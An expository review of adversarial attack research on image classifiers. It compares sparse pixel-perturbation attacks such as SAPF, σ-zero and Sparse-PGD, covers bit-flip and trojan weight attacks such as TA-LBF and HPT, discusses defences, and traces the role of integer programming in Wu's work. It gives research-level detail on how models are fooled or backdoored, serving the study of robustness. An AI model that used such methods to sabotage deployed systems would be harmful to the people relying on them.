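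SAPF's main drawback is its running time. PGD ℓ0+ℓ∞ was over 300 times faster on CIFAR-10 and almost 800 times faster on ImageNet. But PGD ℓ0+ℓ∞ failed on 1.4% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 4.4% on ImageNet. It also made larger changes, with ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms both about 2.7 times SAPF's on CIFAR-10, and 7.6 and 6.3 times SAPF's on ImageNet. An attacker who only needs a wrong answer would probably prefer PGD ℓ0+ℓ∞, while SAPF suits someone who wants a small change and can wait 19 minutes per image.

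### Do the positions reveal fragile regions?

Fan and colleagues argue that a sparse attack shows which parts of an image matter to the prediction and are easy to disturb. In their examples, most changes fall on the main object, and attacks on the same image with four different targets change many of the same positions. For a picture of a dog, they also compared the attacked positions with a heatmap of the regions that drive the classification, to separate important regions that resist attack from those that don't. The evidence is a few pictures, with no count over the whole test set.

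With SAPF-VI, a different weighting moved the changes in the conch photograph even though the image, model and target stayed the same, which is a reason for caution in interpreting where the changes fall. Their location also depends on the algorithm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two attacks that favour sparse changes and finds that one concentrates more on the main object, even when the two use nearly the same norm. The difference largely disappears on adversarially trained models.

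Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, measured how much an attack's changes overlap with the boxes that mark the objects in ImageNet images. Their own attack scored 0.126, while three others scored between 0.001 and 0.006. The score's denominator includes the size of the box, so an attack that changes few entries gets a low score even if all its changes lie inside the box. But such large differences between attacks suggest that the positions of the changes depend as much on the attack as on the image.

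A more practical test supports part of the claim. In *AdvMask*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) used a different sparse attack to find sensitive points in training images, then covered small squares around some of these points during training. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 96.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.61% when the squares surrounded random points. The attacked positions therefore carry some information about what a classifier relies on, but this doesn't show that they mark an image's fragile regions. Nobody has run the same test with SAPF's positions.

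### Is the factorization more important than the solver?

In their supplement, Fan and colleagues call the factorization into magnitude and position their "most valuable and interesting contribution", and describe the mixed integer program and the algorithm as consequences of it. Their experiments can't confirm this ranking, because none combined the factorization with a different solver. Later researchers did this in attacks that still multiply magnitudes by a mask but choose the mask in other ways.

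In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network that takes an image and produces both the magnitudes and the mask. They wanted attacks that transfer, so that a change computed on one model also fools another. Training requires a large set of images, but afterwards each attack takes 0.006 seconds. The full method changed 0.46% of the pixels. When they removed the mask and penalized the size of the change directly, the attack changed 82.88%. They cite SAPF among earlier attacks but do not credit it when they introduce their own factorization.

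*AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also uses a neural network to produce the mask, but optimizes it separately for each image. A function gradually pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1 during the attack. The paper describes SAPF as similar to its own method. On CIFAR-10, penalizing the change itself left 2,436 entries changed on average, and penalizing a mask reduced this to 463. Adding the network that produces the mask reduced it further to 320 and raised the success rate from 91.8% to 100%. Most of the gain in sparsity came from the mask, but how the attack chose the mask also mattered.

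In SAIF, Imtiaz and colleagues let the mask take values between 0 and 1 and optimize it with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Each step uses the gradient to find the k entries that should help the attack most, then moves the mask part of the way towards selecting only those entries. The paper mentions SAPF's "factorized objective", but mainly to criticize its solver as slow and unreliable. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) give every pixel a continuous score and select the pixels with the highest scores. If the selection stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores. They credit the factorization to SAIF, not to SAPF, which used it earlier.

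These results largely support Fan and colleagues' ranking. The factorization works with several solvers, and none of these later attacks uses Lp-Box ADMM.

### Comparisons with SAPF

Li and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, testing SAPF on CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG19, and one random target per image. They set SAPF and C&W-ℓ0 to change about as many entries as AutoAdversary did. All three attacks always succeeded.

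| Attack | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ0, smaller budget | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W-ℓ0 | 327 | 0.542 | 0.068 | 137 | 0.691 | 0.118 | 33 |
| SAPF | 322 | 0.523 | 0.085 | 134 | 0.718 | 0.159 | 396 |
| AutoAdversary | 320 | 0.532 | 0.031 | 131 | 0.689 | 0.063 | 15 |

SAPF's 46% advantage over C&W-ℓ0 in the 2020 experiments shrank to less than 4% here. At the smaller budget, SAPF had the largest ℓ2 norm of the three. It was also about 27 times slower than AutoAdversary. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned SAPF less carefully than its inventors did. Even so, the result suggests SAPF's lead depended on the network, the settings or the generous budgets of the original test. *AdvMask* prints identical SAPF figures, but the two papers share authors, so this is not a second measurement.

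Li and colleagues could not get SAPF's official code to converge on ImageNet, so they copied the 2020 paper's figures for the easiest targets. Their ImageNet table therefore doesn't compare the two attacks under equal conditions. In it, AutoAdversary changed 5,592 entries with an ℓ2 norm of 2.223, while SAPF changed 37,275 with an ℓ2 norm of 0.586.

Imtiaz and colleagues also report that SAPF failed on ImageNet at every budget they tested, including targeted attacks with k between 100 and 2,000 and no limit on the size of each change. This conflicts with Fan and colleagues' own experiment, in which SAPF succeeded with k as low as 100 on the same type of network. Imtiaz and colleagues write that SAPF needs extensive tuning, which may explain the disagreement. Because two separate groups failed to reproduce its convergence on ImageNet, the claim that it always converged holds at most for its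 inventors' settings.

In the same study, SAIF succeeded in 56% of targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 100 entries, and in all of them with 600, or 0.2% of the image. It took 15 seconds per image, compared with 1,142 for SAPF. Some of the study's times may not be new measurements, since its figure for PGD ℓ0+ℓ∞, 1.46 seconds, is the same as in Fan and colleagues' supplement. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) also uses SAPF as a baseline.

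### Stronger attacks and defences

The most effective recent attacks have not been compared with SAPF directly. One of them, σ-zero, has no mask at all. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed entries with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An unchanged entry adds 0 to this sum, and an entry that changes by 0.3 adds about 0.99. Unlike the true count, the sum has a slope that gradient steps can follow. After each step, the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the model misclassifies the image and lowers it while the model classifies it correctly, which adjusts the sparsity for each image.

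On a standard ImageNet network, σ-zero's median attack changed five entries and took 1.2 seconds. σ-zero also beat three attacks with fixed budgets, including Sparse-PGD, in 17 of 18 settings. A strong sparse attack therefore needs neither a 0-or-1 variable nor the factorization. Such attacks also take much less computation than they used to, since σ-zero used 1,000 gradient steps per image. These results don't measure how much better σ-zero is than SAPF, because the two attacks solve different problems. σ-zero accepts any wrong answer and minimizes the number of changed entries, while SAPF must produce a chosen answer and minimizes the ℓ2 norm for a given k.

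Some defences defeat gradient-based attacks but are less robust to other attacks. Zhong and Liu therefore combined two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that needs no gradients, in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack. The ensemble runs the three attacks in turn, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail.

By changing 20 pixels per CIFAR-10 image, the ensemble reduced a standard network's accuracy from 93.9% to zero. Four networks trained against dense attacks with a limit of 8/255 kept only 5% to 7% accuracy. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that such training gives little protection against sparse attacks.

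Training on sparse attacks works much better. Zhong and Liu's best defence, sTRADES, trains on images attacked by Sparse-PGD. It classified 89.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 61.7% under the full ensemble. Its accuracy stayed above 80% under Sparse-PGD alone, so most of the successful attacks came from the random search. Testing only with a gradient-based attack, such as SAPF, would have considerably overstated the defence's robustness.

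Robustness to scattered pixel changes doesn't carry over well to changes of other shapes. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a related defence kept 61.2% accuracy when the attacker could change any 200 pixels, but only 10% when the attacker could change two 10 × 10 patches, also 200 pixels in total. Training on patches raised the accuracy against them to 35.8%.

Such training also takes a lot of computation, because Zhong and Liu run 20 attack steps for every batch of images. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* finds that the training loss is more "craggy" under an ℓ0 limit than under the other norms, which hinders methods that need less computation.

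## How far did integer programming shape Wu's other attack research?

SAPF was one of several papers in which Wu and his co-authors applied Lp-Box ADMM to neural networks. They represented each yes-or-no choice with a 0-or-1 variable, fixed or limited the number of yes choices, and used the solver to find the variables' values. They did this in 2019 to make networks smaller, and from 2021 to attack the bits a computer uses to store a network.

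### Choosing which filters to keep

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, small blocks of weights that each respond to a particular pattern. Pruning removes some of the filters so that the network needs less memory and computation. The usual procedure trains the network, ranks the filters by a score such as the size of their weights, deletes the lowest and trains the rest again. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Compressing Convolutional Neural Networks via Factorized Convolutional Filters*, object that such a ranking takes no account of the retraining that follows. They multiply each filter Wᵢ by a 0-or-1 variable vᵢ and train both together:

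minimize the training loss with filters vᵢWᵢ, with vᵢ ∈ {0, 1} and Σvᵢ = k in each layer

SAPF used the same factorization a year later. Both methods alternate between gradient steps on the real numbers and Lp-Box ADMM on the 0-or-1 variables. In pruning, each of these variables controls a whole filter, while a selection factor in SAPF controls a single entry. SAPF penalizes selection factors that have the wrong total, whereas Li and colleagues require the copy of v in the box to have exactly the right total, so they must solve a small quadratic program at each update.

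Five of the six people who wrote the pruning paper also worked on SAPF. Fan and colleagues called the factorization their most valuable contribution, but the order of publication suggests it came from the group's work on compression.

To test joint training, Li and colleagues removed 45% of the weights from a 56-layer network that had 93.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10. After retraining, the network reached 91.14% with filters removed at random, 92.09% with filters ranked by size, and 92.89% with their own method. Before any retraining, another version of their method kept 91.44% accuracy, while ranking left the network at 10%, no better than guessing. That version lost half a percentage point when they rounded its variables to 0 or 1, because the solver had stopped very close to those values but not on them.

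The integer program doesn't determine how many filters each layer should keep. When Li and colleagues removed about 70% of the weights and pruned every layer equally, accuracy fell by 2.33 points. It fell by only 0.75 points when they set a separate number for each layer, but the network then saved less computation. They chose those numbers by ranking all the filters by size, the kind of ranking they had criticized.

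### Flipping the bits of a stored network

*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents TA-LBF, an attack that changes the model instead of the image. It makes a deployed network assign one chosen image to a chosen class while keeping its other predictions mostly the same. The 0-or-1 variables in TA-LBF are the bits in the computer's memory, whereas in SAPF and in pruning they were a way of writing the problem.

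Deployed networks often store each weight as a whole number that the computer multiplies by a fixed step size Δ. With 8 bits, v₈ to v₁, the weight is

(−128v₈ + 64v₇ + 32v₆ + 16v₅ + 8v₄ + 4v₃ + 2v₂ + v₁) · Δ

The bits 00000101 therefore stand for 5Δ. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 4Δ, but flipping the first changes it to −123Δ, a move of 128 steps. A single flip can turn one of the smallest weights in a layer into one of the largest in magnitude.

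TA-LBF considers only the last layer, and only the weights that feed the scores of two classes, the image's true class and the target. In ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, each class has 512 such weights, so there are 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192 bits. The attacker can choose seven of them in about 5 × 10²³ ways. If b is the original list of bits and b̂ the altered one, the problem is

minimize L₁(b̂) + λL₂(b̂), with every bit of b̂ equal to 0 or 1 and at most k bits changed

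The first loss, L₁, is computed on the chosen image. Let m be the highest score that any class except the true one had before the attack. L₁ reaches zero when the target's score is above m and the true class's score is below m, both by a set margin. The second loss, L₂, is the cross-entropy on a small set of other images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet. It rises if the model starts to misclassify them.

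The number of changed bits is the Hamming distance between b and b̂. A count has no useful slope, but for lists of zeros and ones it equals the squared Euclidean distance ‖b − b̂‖², because each bit contributes 0² = 0 if it stays the same and (±1)² = 1 if it flips. For example, (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) differ by (0, −1, 0, 1), whose squares add up to 2, the number of flipped bits. The equality holds only when every value is 0 or 1. While the solver is still working with fractions, four half-flipped bits count as one flip, so the limit on flips becomes accurate only as the values approach 0 or 1.

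The solver is SAPF's with small changes. An extra variable turns the "at most k" constraint into an equation, and each round updates the bits with five gradient steps. As with SAPF, no convergence guarantee applies because the steps are inexact, so Bai and colleagues rely on good convergence in practice.

This problem is in one respect much easier than SAPF's, because only the last layer changes and each class's score is therefore a weighted sum of bits. To change the prediction for the chosen image alone, an attacker could rank the bits by their effect on the two scores and flip the most effective ones. The bits depend on each other only through L₂, which protects the other images. Even with L₂, both losses would be convex if the bits could take fractional values, so any local minimum of the relaxed problem would be a global one. Exact methods such as branch-and-bound could use this to measure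 how far a solution is from the best possible. Bai and colleagues compared TA-LBF with other attacks, not with other solvers for the same integer program.

### Results and assumptions

They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset. The table shows the results for 8-bit ResNets, which had 69.50% accuracy on ImageNet and 92.16% on CIFAR-10 before the attack. GDA changes weights by gradient descent, FSA is also designed to keep the number of changed weights small, and T-BFA searches for bits that make the model misclassify a whole class.

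| Attack | ImageNet: ASR | Flips | Accuracy after | Seconds per image | CIFAR-10: ASR | Flips | Accuracy after | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA | 79.3% | 24.57 | 68.71% | 19 | 98.7% | 9.91 | 87.56% | 35 |
| FSA | 99.7% | 441.21 | 69.27% | 65 | 98.9% | 185.51 | 88.38% | 2.7 |
| GDA | 100% | 18.54 | 69.26% | 62 | 99.8% | 26.83 | 86.73% | 0.7 |
| TA-LBF | 100% | 7.37 | 69.41% | 223 | 100% | 5.57 | 88.20% | 113 |

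TA-LBF always succeeded and needed the fewest flips, though it was the slowest of the four. Bai and colleagues attribute the low number of flips mainly to the limit k, which the other attacks lack. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the limit than for Lp-Box ADMM. Part of the difference also arises because GDA doesn't use the extra images that help preserve accuracy, and T-BFA was built to make a broader change than TA-LBF.

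The attack is easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where accuracy falls by almost four points, probably because the two classes whose weights it alters make up a fifth of the images in CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% of those in ImageNet. The damage on ImageNet may also be concentrated in those two classes, which the small average loss would hide. A fall of 0.09 points is about 45 of the 50,000 validation images, and the two classes have only 100 images between them. If most of the new errors are in those classes, the model has become unreliable for both.

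Bai and colleagues also tested two defences. The first, piece-wise clustering, trains the network to avoid weights close to zero. TA-LBF still succeeded every time against it, but the average number of flips rose to 51.11 on ImageNet and 18.93 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure probably exaggerates the protection, because the search for k started at 50 in that test instead of 5, and the attack used close to 50 flips for most images. The CIFAR-10 search still started at 5. Piece-wise clustering also reduced the ImageNet model's accuracy from 69.50% to 63.62%. The second defence, doubling the network's width, increased accuracy but hardly hindered the attack, which needed 8.48 flips on ImageNet and 8.79 on CIFAR-10.

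All these results assume an attacker who knows the model's structure, its weights and where they sit in memory, has some correctly labelled images, and can flip any chosen bit, for instance with Row Hammer or a laser beam. The experiments measure what a given set of flips does to a model, not how easily an attacker could produce exactly those flips in a working device.

### Adding a trigger to the bit flips

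TA-LBF has only 0-or-1 variables. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to a mixed integer program by adding a trigger, a small square that the attacker pastes onto an image. The altered model should assign every image with the trigger to the target class and classify other images normally. The 0-or-1 variables are the bits of the whole last layer, about four million for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and the continuous variables are the square's colours. The attack updates both in each round, but the attacker chooses the square's position and size beforehand.

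On the 8-bit ImageNet model, the attack succeeded on 95.63% of images with an average of 3.4 bit flips, and accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 69.50% to 69.45%. TBT, an earlier attack that designs the trigger before choosing which bits to flip, had a similar success rate but needed 605 flips.

The attack needs far fewer flips when the trigger is larger. On CIFAR-10, a 6 × 6 square required 14.9 flips and reduced accuracy to 51.84%, while a 10 × 10 square required 4.3 and left accuracy at 88.82%. With a 16 × 16 square, which covers a quarter of the image, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time with an average of 0.1 flips. At that size, the attack is essentially an adversarial patch like Karmon and colleagues' LaVAN, and the integer part of the program contributes almost nothing.

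A large square is also easy to notice. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, replaced it with faint noise and slight shifts in pixel positions. Wu was not an author, but their attack, HPT, uses his box-and-sphere reformulation to choose which bits to flip. It flipped 10 of the model's 88 million bits and succeeded on 95.2% of ImageNet images, while accuracy on clean images fell from 69.5% to 68.6%. Fifteen participants rated how hard the changes were to see, from 1 to 5. HPT averaged 4.0, and the best older attack averaged 2.7.

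Bai and colleagues also tested whether choosing the bits and the trigger together improves the attack. On ImageNet, the trigger alone succeeded 70.5% of the time. Adding bit flips in a separate second stage raised this to 89.2%, and optimizing both together raised it to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the three figures were much closer, at 90.9%, 93.2% and 94.1%. This is good evidence for joint optimization, at least on ImageNet, but it doesn't show that joint optimization requires Lp-Box ADMM.

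The results of ProFlip, an attack that finds bits by a step-by-step search, suggest that an attack can succeed with few flips without integer programming. For one target class on ImageNet, ProFlip needed 15 flips for a 94.3% success rate, and HPT needed 14 for 97.6%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ProFlip had a 94.5% success rate against HPT's 82.2% and used three fewer flips. HPT had the harder task because its trigger is much less visible. Still, HPT needed far fewer flips than TBT mostly because TBT's search method is weak.

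Defences against HPT had mixed results. Piece-wise clustering reduced its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 86.6% when the attacker could flip about as many bits as before, but raising the limit brought the rate back to 93.2%, with 43 flips. Averaging neighbouring pixels before classification worked better, reducing the success rate to 64.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about five points. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, concluded that defences confined to one stage of a model's life are not enough against attackers who combine several stages. An attack that changes both the stored model and its input is one such combination.

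### The rest of Wu's attacks

Wu has co-authored close to 30 papers that present attacks. Three of them, on SAPF, TA-LBF and the versatile weight attack, are built on Lp-Box ADMM and appeared within about three years. Most of the others use different methods.

The clearest contrast is with Wu's black-box attacks, which don't use integer programming. In 2020, the same year as SAPF, Wu worked with Weilun Chen and others on the random sign flip attack, for an attacker who sees only the model's final answer. It reverses the signs of randomly chosen entries in the change to an image and keeps the result if the model still gives a wrong answer. Choosing the signs could be written as an integer program, since each sign has two possible values, but Lp-Box ADMM, as SAPF and TA-LBF use it, needs the gradient of the model's loss, which this attacker can't compute. A later black-box attack by Wu and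 others learns a probability distribution over useful changes from earlier attacks, and it doesn't need 0-or-1 variables either.

Wu's 2019 attack on image captioning comes closer to integer programming, because words are discrete. The attacker fixes some words of the caption and leaves the others open. Wu and his co-authors treated the open words as hidden variables in a method called structured output learning. They did not use Lp-Box ADMM for this discrete problem, although Wu and Ghanem had already published it.

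Much of Wu's later work is on backdoor attacks, in which the attacker usually tampers with the training data so that the model responds to a hidden trigger. This work is mainly about designing triggers, such as ones that differ from image to image, and has extended to models that generate video from text. Choosing which training examples to poison involves a yes-or-no decision about each one, but that choice is not the main subject of this work.

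Bai and colleagues, with Wu as a corresponding author, write that Lp-Box ADMM inspired their reformulation. They also list pruning, clustering, MAP inference and adversarial attacks as tasks on which the solver performs well. These statements by Wu and his coauthors show that the solver directly influenced particular papers and that Wu regards it as a general tool, but not that integer programming guided his attack research as a whole.

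Wu's survey of the field, *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023; accepted by the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025), groups attacks by when they happen. It places backdoor attacks at training, weight attacks at deployment, and adversarial examples at inference. SAPF and TA-LBF therefore fall into separate groups, even though they share a formulation and a solver. According to the survey, research on the three kinds of attack developed almost independently. Wu's use of Lp-Box ADMM, first for adversarial examples and then for weight attacks, is an exception.

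The publication record suggests that integer programming strongly influenced a small part of Wu's work. It was most useful to him when the attacker had full access to the model and had to pick a limited number of items, such as image entries or stored bits. In most of his other attacks, the difficulty was working without gradients or designing a trigger.
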